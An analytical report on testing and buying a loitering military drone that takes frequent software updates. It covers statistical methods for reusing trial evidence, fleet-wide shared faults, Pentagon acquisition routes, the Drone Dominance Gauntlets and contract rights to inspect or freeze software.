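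Discarding the trials of release 14 seems wasteful if release 15 is mostly the same software. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticizes the common practice of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. The power prior, a compromise used in medical statistics, counts each old trial as a fraction of a new one.

The calculation needs a starting belief, or prior. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before the test. After n clean trials, the probability that the rate is above p is (1 − p)^(n+1), so 298 trials are enough for the 1 percent claim, one fewer than before. Now let release 14 have 299 clean trials, each with weight w. Release 15 needs n new clean trials, where

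0.99^(1 + 299w + n) ≤ 0.05.

At half weight, the old trials count as 149.5 new ones, and 148 new trials without a failure restore the 1 percent claim. The table gives the results for other weights and the chance that an unsatisfactory release passes.

| Weight of each old trial | New clean trials needed | Chance that a release flagging 1% of ambulances passes | Chance that a release flagging 2% passes |
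|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 298 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 223 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 23% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 73 | 48% | 23% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

If testers halve the weight of all earlier trials at every release, the total number of trials for the year falls from 7,774 to 4,023. But if the earlier trials deserve less weight than that, a release at the limit is more than four times as likely to pass.

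The 299 old trials cannot justify the weight given to them, because they record only how release 14 behaved. The record would be the same whether the company then changed one line of code or retrained the whole model. New trials help a little more, since a run of failures would show that the releases differ, but trials without failures reveal little about how similar the releases are. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when statisticians let the data determine the weight. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the weight, so that its average is 0.5, even perfectly matching results from enormous samples raise that average only to about 0.6. The paper explains that, for judging how similar two data sets are, each set counts as one observation, however many trials it contains.

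The weight therefore has to be based on knowledge of what the company changed. An engineer who has confirmed that release 16 altered only the battery display can defend a weight close to 1. A weight for release 15 is much harder to defend because retraining affects the component that the trials measured. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that judging one software product by experience with another would require a convincing measure of their similarity, and that no such measure existed.

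### Asking whether the new release is any worse

Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start instead from how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the least favorable prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs. In their example, a self-driving car has gone 69 million miles without a death. Given strong prior confidence in its design, this is enough to claim that it is as safe as a human driver. An updated version needs no new miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, about 19 million if the assessor is 99 percent sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80 percent sure.

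The same formula works for the drone. Assume that the assessor was 90 percent sure, before any trials, that release 14 flagged no more than 0.1 percent of ambulances, and that release 14 then had 299 clean trials. The number of new clean trials that release 15 needs for the 1 percent claim is

- none, if the assessor is 99 percent sure that it is no worse
- 56, at 95 percent
- 134, at 90 percent
- 223, at 80 percent.

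The amount of testing required depends heavily on an opinion that is hard to check. Few people could explain why they were 95 percent sure about a retrained model rather than 90 percent, yet the difference more than doubles the testing.

Using the evidence from release 14 can require more testing than ignoring it. If the assessor ignored that evidence entirely and had the original 90 percent confidence in release 15 itself, 83 clean trials would be enough. Using the old evidence can require more because being fairly sure that a release is no worse than its predecessor is a weaker starting point than being fairly sure that it is very good. Beyond a certain point, more clean trials of the old version even increase the number needed for the new one, because a very long clean run suggests that the old version was almost perfect, and an update can more easily be worse than an almost perfect product.

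Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the same approach for a car whose software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. Given 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, a weight of 0.12 each, and each additional winter scenario counts for less. They leave software updates to future work. Their figure depends on their assumptions, but in light of it, half weight looks too high for a drone whose recognition model has changed.

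Srivastava lists the components that each piece of evidence depends on and does not give the evidence a numerical weight. The size of a change determines whether the evidence stands, needs a review, needs a new test or becomes invalid. This resembles the incremental certification that Sofia and colleagues propose for German systems.

Srivastava's rule is easier to apply than a weight of 0.37, but someone still has to decide whether retraining on 500 winter images is a minor or major change, and the company would prefer to call it minor. The rule also doesn't model the cumulative effect of many small patches. Srivastava recommends that each organization set a limit on their total, which would be essential for a product with 26 releases a year.

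It is probably best to carry over the drone's earlier trials only for components the company can prove it did not change, and to disregard the old recognition trials after retraining unless direct comparisons of the two releases justify giving them any weight.

### What the count takes for granted

All of these numbers rest on assumptions that are reasonable for tossing a coin and doubtful for a battlefield.

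The first assumption is that trials are independent. A drone that circles an ambulance for a minute may record over a thousand images, but these are not a thousand trials, because a model that gets one image right will probably get the next one right too. Repeated flights have the same problem. A drone might make ten passes at each of 30 ambulances without a failure. If the ten passes at one ambulance always turn out alike, the 300 passes amount to only 30 trials, and the test can rule out failure rates above 9.5 percent rather than above 1 percent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calls independence between successive decisions approximate at best. Testers can reduce the problem by changing the vehicle, place, light and direction of approach between trials, but these changes also make trials expensive.

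The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the drone's actual use. If 60 of the 299 trials took place in fog, then even with no failures they can rule out only fog failure rates above about 5 percent. A lawyer who wants a 1 percent limit in each of five kinds of weather needs 299 trials in each, or 1,495 in total. The overall failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. In the seasonal example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, dangerous scenarios make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, so the same car has a different failure rate in each season.

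An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. If the model misreads one vehicle in 1,000 because of an unusual paint pattern, the failure rate is 0.1 percent only as long as the pattern turns up by chance. Once the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every truck, the rate for those trucks could approach 100 percent. Srivastava similarly argues that people who deliberately misuse AI systems change how often they attack in response to the safeguards, so results hold only for the effort and the version that testers tried. Testers should therefore report results from attacks by a skilled opposing team separately instead of averaging them with results from ordinary flights.

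Finally, somebody has to score the trials correctly. Salako and Muhammad found that logs that record failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to be cautious. The drone's log therefore has to distinguish a missed tank from a wrongly flagged ambulance. When an operator calls off a dive, analysts have to use the sensor data to reconstruct what the drone would have done next. A buyer who counts every interrupted dive as clean would miss any errors the operator caught.

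### One fault in every drone

Drones on the same release carry the same model, so a trial on one counts for the others as long as their cameras and computers match. A fleet can therefore collect evidence faster than a single drone. In Kalra and Paddock's example, the driving that takes 100 cars 12.5 years would take one car 1,250 years.

The disadvantage is that every drone also has the same faults. For example, there could be two fleets of 1,000 drones in which each drone meets one ambulance a day. In one fleet, the failures are unrelated and each drone has a 1 percent chance of attacking, so the fleet attacks about ten ambulances a day. In the other, the model is safe in all weather except a rare kind of haze that covers the whole front one day in a hundred. The fleet attacks all 1,000 ambulances on that day and none on the others. Both fleets average ten attacks a day, but the second could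 pass months of testing without showing its fault. A test spread over many days is more likely to find such a fault than one with the same number of trials packed into a week.

Shared faults also weaken cross-checks between machines. A buyer might require two drones to agree before either attacks. If each wrongly flags 1 percent of ambulances as targets and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one ambulance in 10,000. Two copies of one model, looking at the same vehicle from similar angles, would both be wrong far more often, because they would usually make the same mistake.

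Buying the second model from another company helps, but less than multiplying the two models' failure rates suggests. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson obtained 27 separately written versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. An ambulance covered in mud is probably hard for any recognition model to identify.

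Without evidence about how often two models fail together, the joint failure rate could be anywhere from zero to the lower of the two individual rates, which is 1 percent here. To claim a joint failure rate of one in 10,000, the buyer would need 29,956 clean trials of the pair together. Butler and Finelli likewise concluded that engineers who cannot assume flight software failures are independent have to measure joint failures directly, which returns them to the original testing problem.

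### Getting more from fewer flights

Testers can save flights in several ways, but each saving depends on an assumption of its own.

In **designed experiments**, testers choose which combinations of conditions to test. Four kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, four kinds of vehicle, three levels of light, and jamming on or off make 384 combinations, but a suitable plan of 16 flights includes every pair of conditions at least once, such as snow with an ambulance or jamming with darkness. Testers can also record the model's score for each vehicle, not only whether the score crossed the attack threshold. If ambulances in snow score just below the threshold, testers have a warning before any trial fails.

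The plan assumes that most failures come from one condition or a combination of two. If the model fails only on ambulances in snow at dusk, 16 flights may easily miss the problem. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software often fails on obscure combinations of events, without the gradual decline that a mechanical part shows under growing stress. A designed experiment is therefore a good way to find weaknesses and learn which conditions matter, but a poor way to establish a failure rate. Even if testers had picked the conditions at random, 16 flights without a failure could not rule out failure rates below 17 percent.

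**Scenario coverage** is a record of which situations the tests have included. It corrects a weakness of random sampling, which produces few examples of rare situations. If 2 percent of the ambulances in an area are tracked, 299 random trials will include about six of them, and six trials without a failure cannot rule out a 39 percent failure rate. Testers can instead stage 100 approaches to tracked ambulances and weight those results at 2 percent when they calculate the overall failure rate. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

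The saving depends on knowing the shares. If the enemy moves its wounded mostly in tracked vehicles, the 2 percent figure and the overall rate are both wrong. A report that tests covered "100 percent of scenarios" means only that testers tried every scenario on their list. Salako and Muhammad cite researchers who want scenario testing to have firmer rules for when to stop and how to estimate the remaining risk. Until such rules exist, a buyer should ask for the number of trials and failures in each scenario, not the percentage covered.

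Simulation can replace some live trials even when it is inexact. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct for the simulator's errors. Testers run a small number of trials both live and in simulation, measure the average difference, and apply it to a much larger set of simulated trials. If 2,000 simulated trials give a 90 percent recognition rate, and the live rate was 15 points lower in the paired trials, the corrected estimate is 75 percent. In the paper's experiments with robots handling objects, this method reduced the number of live trials needed by 20 to 25 percent. The advantage disappeared when the simulator was too inaccurate.

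The method suits the claim that the drone finds armored vehicles, where successes and failures are both common. It helps less with the ambulance claim, because if the paired trials contain no failures of either kind, they cannot reveal a rare error that the simulator leaves out. Ruling out such an error still takes many live trials. Cheap computing has made the number of simulated tests much less of a constraint, as Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011, but this shifts the doubt to whether the simulator and the automatic scoring are correct. Testers also need new paired trials after each retraining.

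**Targeted regression tests** repeat the cases that a change is most likely to affect, which is the kind of check the autonomy directive requires. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide to testing business software, warns that a change which improves 90 percent of cases can make the other 10 percent worse. It recommends keeping a set of known cases and rerunning it after every change. For the drone, the set would include every ambulance that an earlier release flagged. Rerunning the set would catch the return of old faults with little effort, but passing it would not establish a failure rate, because the cases are not a random sample and the company may have trained the system on them.

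Recorded flights allow a more powerful comparison. The buyer can keep the video from earlier trials and missions, withhold it from the company, and run both releases on it. Any ambulance that release 15 flags is either one that release 14 would also have flagged or a new mistake, so release 15's failure rate cannot exceed release 14's failure rate plus the rate of new mistakes. Suppose 299 clean live trials show that release 14's failure rate is below 1 percent, and 2,995 separate recorded encounters without a new mistake show that the rate of new mistakes is below 0.1 percent. The buyer can then be at least 90 percent confident that release 15 flags less than 1.1 percent of ambulances, because each of the two findings has a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

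This takes a few hours of computing and gives the buyer a measured reason to reuse old evidence, instead of a guessed weight. It works only if the recordings resemble current conditions and the new release would have flown roughly the same path. If release 15 turns earlier or approaches at a lower altitude, its camera would capture images that no recording contains. The buyer therefore still needs some live flights after any change to how the drone moves.

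A buyer can also save flights by asking the company to retrain less often. If the company updates its ordinary code every two weeks but retrains the recognition model only four times a year, full retesting of the ambulance claim takes 1,196 trials a year instead of 7,774. But soldiers may then wait up to three months for a model that recognizes a new disguise. For urgent cases, the ministry could accept a retrained model after the recorded comparison and a short set of flights, and restrict it to areas without civilian traffic until the remaining trials are complete.

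## How rapid buying routes carry new software into service

The number of these trials a release gets depends partly on how the Pentagon buys the drone. On the traditional route for major weapons, DOT&E must report before full production begins. Newer companies often sell through faster routes. These have fewer fixed checkpoints and give the office that wants the product more say over how much testing is enough.

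### The four main routes

The **Software Acquisition Pathway** covers software delivered in frequent releases instead of as one finished product. A 2022 Department of Defense guidebook divides it into a path for applications on commercial hardware and a path for software embedded in weapons. A loitering drone's recognition model would take the embedded path, while the Pentagon could buy the airframe by a different route.

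The middle tier is for work that a program can finish within five years. Under "rapid prototyping," a program builds and demonstrates a prototype, and under "rapid fielding," it buys a product that needs little further development.

A **prototype agreement**, or "other transaction", is a contract that can be combined with other routes. Most ordinary federal contract rules don't apply to it, so the Pentagon and the company negotiate their own terms on testing and data. If the company won the agreement in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can usually order production without another competition.

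**Urgent purchases** meet a pressing need from troops in the field, normally within two years.

The Department of Defense's general instruction on operational testing applies to all its buying pathways, but DOT&E chooses which systems go on its oversight list. The department's 2024 manual, *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software*, adds more detailed rules and also covers software inside weapons.

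| Route | Required tests | Who can relax them | DOT&E's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Acquisition Pathway | A test strategy, automated tests and operational testing of releases | The program's decision authority can tailor the paperwork | Approves exceptions to the software test manual for systems on its list |
| Middle tier | Testing during development and an operational demonstration | The decision authority, within Pentagon policy | The same, but only 15 of roughly 110 efforts were on the list in February 2026 |
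| Prototype agreement | Those in the agreement, plus the normal rules for weapons before operational use | The negotiators, for tests that only the agreement requires | None unless the system is on the list |
| Urgent purchase | A quick operational assessment | The defense secretary can waive testing laws | Sets the procedure for the assessment |

The autonomy directive's testing rules apply to the loitering drone whichever route the Pentagon uses to buy it. In practice, the routes differ mainly in who decides whether the testing was sufficient. If the drone is not on DOT&E's list, a service test agency sets the scope of operational testing, the program manager decides when a release goes to users, and nobody outside the service has to agree. Most middle-tier efforts were not on the list.

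According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, a program that builds an application has one year from its first spending to deliver a version troops can use, "including appropriate operational test". The Defense Acquisition University also notes that decision authorities can choose which documents to require under Pentagon regulations, and when. An official nearing the one-year deadline has a strong reason to decide that a short test is appropriate.

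A faster buying route does not guarantee faster delivery. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs, including 23 on the middle tier that will together cost at least $49 billion. Of 40 programs that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technologies. GAO found that some programs left the route without producing anything troops could use, and that the technologies remained immature in seven of eight programs still on it.

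Starting with immature technology also weakens the test evidence. If the drone's recognition model is still changing substantially when the five years end, the operational demonstration covers only an interim version. GAO recommended that programs either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. Many of the programs in GAO's report are large projects such as hypersonic missiles and satellites, so its figures are weaker evidence about small drones that already fly. But a drone with a mature airframe can still have an immature recognition model, so a buyer should assess the two separately.

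### The 2025 orders and the 2026 drone office

In March 2025, Hegseth made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred route for all Pentagon software, including software in weapons. On April 9, President Trump issued Executive Order 14265, which, according to GAO, required Hegseth to submit plans for reforming acquisition and to oversee a review that would remove unnecessary internal rules. On November 7, Hegseth issued one memo to turn the "Defense Acquisition System" into the "Warfighting Acquisition System" and another to reform how the services agree on requirements.

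The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, made the software preferences standing policy. It keeps the software pathway preferred and makes prototype agreements and "commercial solutions openings" the default ways to invite offers. In a commercial solutions opening, the Pentagon describes a problem and companies propose products. The seller therefore usually writes the specification, and the buyer has to rely mainly on validation.

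The Pentagon also created an office to buy drones faster. On July 1, 2026, it put all uncrewed and autonomous systems under one portfolio manager who reports to the deputy secretary, according to *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Seapower Magazine's reprint of the official announcement. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* that the new office takes authority from the services.

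A single manager could require the same ambulance test for every drone the Pentagon buys, which would be harder to arrange across several services. But the deputy secretary, who is now responsible for getting drones into use quickly, can also waive the autonomy directive's senior reviews.

### From the company's code store to the drone

Suppose the company has retrained the recognition model on winter images and saved release 15 in its code store. The company also owns the "software factory", the tools that build, test and deliver its code. Under the Department of Defense's software test manual, the company would run many of the checks itself and share the data with government testers. The manual divides the work into six phases.

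1. **Planning.** Before the company writes or retrains anything, the program manager defines "done", the conditions a release must meet to move forward. If "done" means only that the model recognizes more armored vehicles in snow, release 15 can meet the definition while flagging more ambulances than before.
2. **Building.** Automated tools test small pieces of code, repeat earlier tests, list the software's components and look for known vulnerabilities. Four of the seven checks in this phase concern security or licensing. A tool that scans source code can find an error in the boundary rule, but not a tendency to confuse ambulances with troop carriers.
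3. **Testing.** Functional tests are the first to check the behavior of the whole system. They feed it inputs and compare its responses with the expected ones. The comparison of releases 14 and 15 on recorded flights would fit here. Security tests continue in parallel.
4. **Delivery.** The release moves to a test environment that resembles real use. Users try it, and operational testers make a preliminary assessment of what it can do. This is the closest the manual comes to government acceptance of a release, although the company organizes the user acceptance test when it owns the factory.
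5. **Deployment.** Operational testers determine whether the system is effective and suitable, and other specialists certify that it works with connected systems. The program manager then decides whether to send the release to users.
6. **Operation.** Operators monitor performance, and the faults they report inform the tests of later releases.

Behavior is therefore checked mainly during testing, delivery and deployment, using criteria set during planning. The manual requires the test strategy to cover realistic missions for each release, which is stricter than many would expect of a rapid route. But the test agency decides how much testing to do, and it places staff alongside the developers only "as resources allow". For release 15, the agency might stage hundreds of approaches to ambulances or review the company's results.

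The September 2026 instruction may make such reviews more common. It directs DOT&E to require that testers accept validated automated tests, performance data and data from systems in use as evidence, provided they have "sufficient operational fidelity". Accepting this evidence is reasonable for the boundary code, because an automated test can check it on thousands of simulated routes. For the recognition model, it is reasonable only if the images resemble the battlefield, and the instruction has no measure of fidelity to settle a disagreement about that between the testers and the company.

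Security approval is a separate decision, in which an authorizing official assesses the cyber risk and grants an "authorization to operate". The Department of Defense is moving from one-time assessments toward continuous authorization, in which the official approves the software factory and its monitoring so that later releases can go out without a full new assessment. This can safely save a lot of time if the monitoring works.

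The name "authorization to operate" is misleading because the authorization covers security, not whether the weapon behaves properly. Release 15 could have no known vulnerabilities and a valid digital signature, which shows that nobody altered it after the company signed it, and still attack ambulances. Under the software test manual, security authorization does not replace operational testing. A buyer should be wary of a company that offers its authorization as evidence of safety.

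Cybersecurity also has the more developed checks. The Pentagon has a security guide for AI systems, and Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that it issued a separate manual on cyber testing during development. The September instruction requires programs to hold periodic, independent government cyber tests even when automated checks provide evidence. It has no equally specific requirement for independent tests of how a trained model chooses targets, although the Pentagon's AI test manual partly covers such tests.

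The last step is installation. A unit near the front may be out of contact for weeks, so one truck could hold drones running releases 13, 14 and 15. The crew needs to know which release each drone carries before a mission, because each release may have different legal and test limits. Technicians can compare a digital fingerprint of the installed files with that of the approved release, then run the model on a few known images to check that it works on the drone's computer.

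The manual also requires testers to confirm that any procedure for rollback (returning to an earlier version) works. Rolling back from release 15 to release 14 would remove a new fault with ambulances but bring back an earlier problem with snow, so the unit would need release 14's operating limits as well as its software.

### Acceptance rules for behavior that varies

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, June 2026) examines how well the software pathway's rules fit a trained model by following two hypothetical programs through the pathway's planning phase. One combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. The other plans fuel-efficient flights and contains no trained model. Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on each of five subjects as explicit, partial or absent.

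The guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting program, it was explicit only about testing. It partly covered data, cybersecurity and traceability, upkeep after delivery, and human oversight.

Even the good rating for testing is conditional, because the core instructions require a test strategy but give little detail on how to accept a system whose performance varies with conditions. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides that detail in supplementary guidance. Lugo and Davis warn that a program office that overlooks this guidance may use tests designed for software that always gives the same answer.

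A tester can check the flight planner by entering a route and confirming that the fuel calculation is correct, but learns very little from seeing the loitering drone correctly ignore one ambulance. An acceptance rule for the drone needs a failure rate, a confidence level and a set of conditions, and testing against it can require hundreds of trials in each kind of weather. A program office that learns this after signing the contract may not have the money or time to run them.

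The study may slightly understate the binding rules on testing because its list of governing documents omits the Pentagon's December 2024 manuals on operational tests of software and of AI. The study is also limited because one analyst made all the ratings and it covers planning documents, not real programs.

Lugo and Davis also found no standard triggers for retraining a model or reauthorizing it after a major change, a more troubling finding for a product with 26 releases a year. They warn that a program may treat a significant change to a model as an ordinary software update. Release 15, with its retrained model, could then go through the same process as release 16, which only changes the battery display.

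They also found no clear requirement to record which data, training settings and model values went into each release. If a drone attacked an ambulance, investigators without that record might be unable to tell whether poor training images or deliberate tampering was the cause.

Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the software pathway, in which a program's plans would have to specify what triggers retraining, rollback and reauthorization. This seems sensible and would not need a new bureaucracy. For the loitering drone, one sentence could cover much of this by requiring a new test of the ambulance claim after any change to the recognition model's internal values.

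### Code that AI writes

AI tools can now write much of a company's ordinary code, which makes frequent releases easier to produce but leaves more code to check. The Department of War's September instruction encourages their use but treats their output as "unverified input". AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Developers remain accountable for the result. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that staff could face consequences if something goes wrong.

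For the drone, a person would have to approve any change an AI tool makes to the boundary code. But someone with 40 such changes to approve before Friday may not examine each one properly. The instruction sensibly extends its review rules to automated tests written by AI. If the same tool writes both the boundary code and its test, and misunderstands which side of the line is forbidden, the faulty code will pass the test.

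These rules have little bearing on release 15, because its main change is a retrained model, not AI-written code. A separate, more relevant part of the instruction requires the responsible organization to define measurable benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify that the results are satisfactory before deployment, and keep monitoring them in use. This partly closes the gap that Lugo and Davis found. But the instruction sets no minimum scores or specific rule for retrained models, so an office could choose a benchmark for finding tanks without also choosing one for sparing ambulances.

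The instruction also exempts software that the Pentagon develops with research or prototype funds until it enters acquisition or operational use. A company could therefore finish a prototype agreement without the records that the instruction would then require.

### The Gauntlet

The Drone Dominance Program selects drones through a series of competitions called Gauntlets. It aims to acquire more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, mainly cheap ones that fly into their targets. The first Gauntlet, at Fort Benning in Georgia, led to orders for about 30,000. The second was at Fort Carson in Colorado. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from its winners, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

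In a program run by the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 platforms from 19 companies. The unit ranked the top five companies in each of two missions, "deep strike" and "close quarters battle". Perennial Autonomy came first in deep strike and Neros came first in close quarters battle. Neros also placed third in deep strike, so nine companies share the planned order.

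Choosing drones through a head-to-head competition is much better than relying on vendors' marketing. The operators came from the military, as in a proper operational test, and competition makes it harder for a company to hide a weak product with a carefully chosen demonstration. The drones also seem to have improved. All 11 platforms in the long-distance evaluation reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10 kilometers. This comparison may overstate the improvement, since those 11 were competing specifically as long-range drones.

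The results that officials announced cover range, price and supply chains, but not how often a drone picked the wrong target, crossed a boundary or failed to stop on command. If a human pilot guides the drone all the way to its target, the pilot bears much of the responsibility for those errors. But a later release could add software that recognizes targets or completes an attack after the radio link fails, and a high rank in September would be no evidence that the new function was safe.

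A competition identifies the best drone, but a buyer checking a prohibition needs a test of whether any drone is good enough. The 1,858 sorties come to about 81 per platform. Even if all 81 had included an ambulance and the drone had ignored every one, the results could rule out only failure rates above about 3.6 percent. A fault that appears once in 1,000 flights would have about an 8 percent chance of appearing in those 81. If that platform supplied 6,000 of the 60,000 drones, the same fault would appear about six times in use.

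The Pentagon expects to hold the third Gauntlet about six months after the second. A company that releases software every two weeks would issue about 13 updates in between, so the last drones it delivered could run software that no operator had flown at Fort Carson. The Pentagon could fix this cheaply by keeping the version that competed, requiring the company to list every later change, and flying a sample from each large delivery. It could also add decoy ambulances to the next Gauntlet and publish the number of wrong attacks beside the ranking. Because companies compete on what the buyer measures, these additions might improve the drones as well as the evidence.

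### The cost of waiting

The strongest reason for accepting thinner evidence is that soldiers may die while they wait for a weapon. The Pentagon's spokesman pointed out in the announcement of the new drone office that adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year. Hegseth made a similar argument about defenses against drones in a memo dated November 5, 2026. He ordered officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates those defenses (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

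Counting the harm from delay is a good idea, but unless officials also count the harm from weapons they approved too soon, their reports will include the tester who asks for another week and omit the one who approves a dangerous interceptor. The memo also sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser before they reach the Pentagon's general counsel. This may speed up the paperwork, but that adviser works for an organization whose job is to get the weapons into use.

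Suppose a new interceptor would save five soldiers a month and a full test takes three months, so 15 soldiers would die during the wait. Suppose also that the interceptor might have a fault that would make it shoot down a friendly aircraft with 40 people aboard, and that the test would certainly find it. The full test then saves lives on balance only if the chance of such a fault is above 37.5 percent. The chance is probably lower for most products that have already flown successfully, so the case for fielding the interceptor without the full test is strong.

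Delaying the interceptor for a one-week test of how it handles friendly aircraft would lead to the loss of a little over one life. If this test found the fault as reliably as the longer one, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of the fault was above about 3 percent. The Pentagon could also use the interceptor immediately at bases where no friendly aircraft fly and finish the longer test before using it elsewhere. An urgent need can justify postponing many tests, but it rarely justifies skipping a short test for the worst failure.

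## What the buyer can inspect and who may change the system

Even a one-week test for the worst failure depends on what the company hands over. A tester who receives only a finished loitering drone can fly it past ambulances and count the mistakes, but cannot tell whether next month's drones will carry the same recognition model. To learn more, the tester needs access the contract may not provide, and some control over who can change the software after delivery.

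### What a tester needs from the company

The table lists the main things a tester might ask for. Source code is the text that programmers write, and model weights are the internal values that a model learns during training. The last column describes typical commercial terms, which a buyer can negotiate.

| Item | What it lets testers do | What they cannot establish without it | Usual in a commercial purchase? |
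|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read the boundary rule and look for cases it misses | Whether some rarely used part of the code lets the drone cross the boundary | Rarely |
| Model weights | Run any release on recorded flights and calculate which disguises would fool it | How two releases differ on the same images | Only inside the product, often encrypted |
| Training data | Check whether test images were also training images | Whether a good score reflects skill or memory | Rarely |
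| Logs | See what the software perceived before each decision | Whether the drone spared an ambulance or failed to see it | Sometimes, often in the company's own format |
| Notice of changes | Choose which tests to repeat | Which earlier results still apply | Short release notes |
| Right to freeze or restore a version | Keep release 14 in use while testing release 15 | Whether the results describe the software now in use | Often for installed software, rarely for an online service |

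Most tests of behavior depend more on running the model than on examining its weights. Testers can compare releases 14 and 15 on recorded flights using only a program that accepts video and returns scores, which a company can supply without revealing the weights. If testers have the weights, they can also calculate which small changes to an image would most alter the model's output, instead of having to look for disguises by trial and error.

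Training data is harder to obtain because it may be the most valuable thing the company owns. The company could instead give testers a digital fingerprint of every training image to compare with those of their secret test images. This would reveal exact copies but miss near-duplicates, such as two photographs of the same ambulance taken a second apart. It would be better to let a few testers examine the images at the company's office, where they could also check whether the data included any tracked ambulances.

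The company can easily notify the buyer of changes, but a vague notice is nearly useless. Suppose the note for release 15 reads "improved winter performance". The company could have retrained the model, adjusted the camera or lowered the score at which the drone attacks. Lowering that score changes only one number, but the drone would also flag more ambulances as targets. A useful notice would list every changed component and setting, and any new training data.

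### What the Pentagon usually gets

The government's rights depend partly on who paid for the work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) explains that the government may obtain data rights when it funds all or part of the development. A company that built its drone with investors' money can therefore withhold more data. For commercial software, the Pentagon has traditionally accepted the license that other customers get, unless that license fails to meet its needs. A program office that wants training records, or the right to restore an old release, should ask before it signs the contract, while competition among bidders still gives it some bargaining power.

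GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, with the Department of Defense making four of the purchases, and analyzed 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. The agencies mostly bought AI as a service, in which the company provides and maintains the capability, instead of as a finished product. GAO considers this often preferable because a model needs continuing assessment. Buying a service is reasonable for an office chatbot, but if a weapon depends on a service that runs on the company's computers, the buyer may have no copy to freeze. The contract for a weapon should therefore also require a stored copy of each release that the government can run by itself.

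Several of GAO's cases show how a missing contract term limits testing:

- The Pentagon first funded Maven, its program for finding possible targets in images, without well-defined requirements, because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed. They are adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.
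- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a planning tool on time. Under its terms, officials could not require the vendor to do further testing after the award.
- Another FEMA project, which assessed disaster damage from aerial images, could not share the model's outputs with federal and state partners because the agency had not obtained the necessary rights.

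A similar gap in the loitering drone's contract could stop a program office from giving flight recordings to an independent test agency. The agency would have to stage new flights to collect data the government had already paid to produce.

More rights can also cost more. Officials responsible for targeting software on the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle told GAO about a proposal to charge around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for licenses alone. The Army rejected it. An annual license weakens any right to freeze a version, because the buyer may lose that right when it stops paying.

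Companies have a fair case for withholding some material. A leak of the weights could help a competitor or an enemy, and a buyer who demands everything may receive no bids. For a small drone, the most sensible priorities are a copy of the software that the government can run, readable logs, detailed notice of changes and the right to restore old releases. With these, the buyer can carry out most of the behavioral tests without requiring the company to publish its methods. A third party can hold the source code and release it to the government if the company closes or withdraws.

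Officials told GAO that they had largely figured out on their own how to buy AI. None of the four agencies required staff to record lessons from these purchases, such as useful contract clauses. GAO recommended that each agency require this, and all four agreed. A shared collection of clauses would help, but GAO's 13 cases were not a representative sample. Apparently none involved a weapon that selects its own targets, so the Pentagon would still have to write clauses for retraining one.

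### Changes that need the government's approval

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it without the federal government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must do this "through contractual clauses or other means". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarizes the requirement as a ban on "kill switches".

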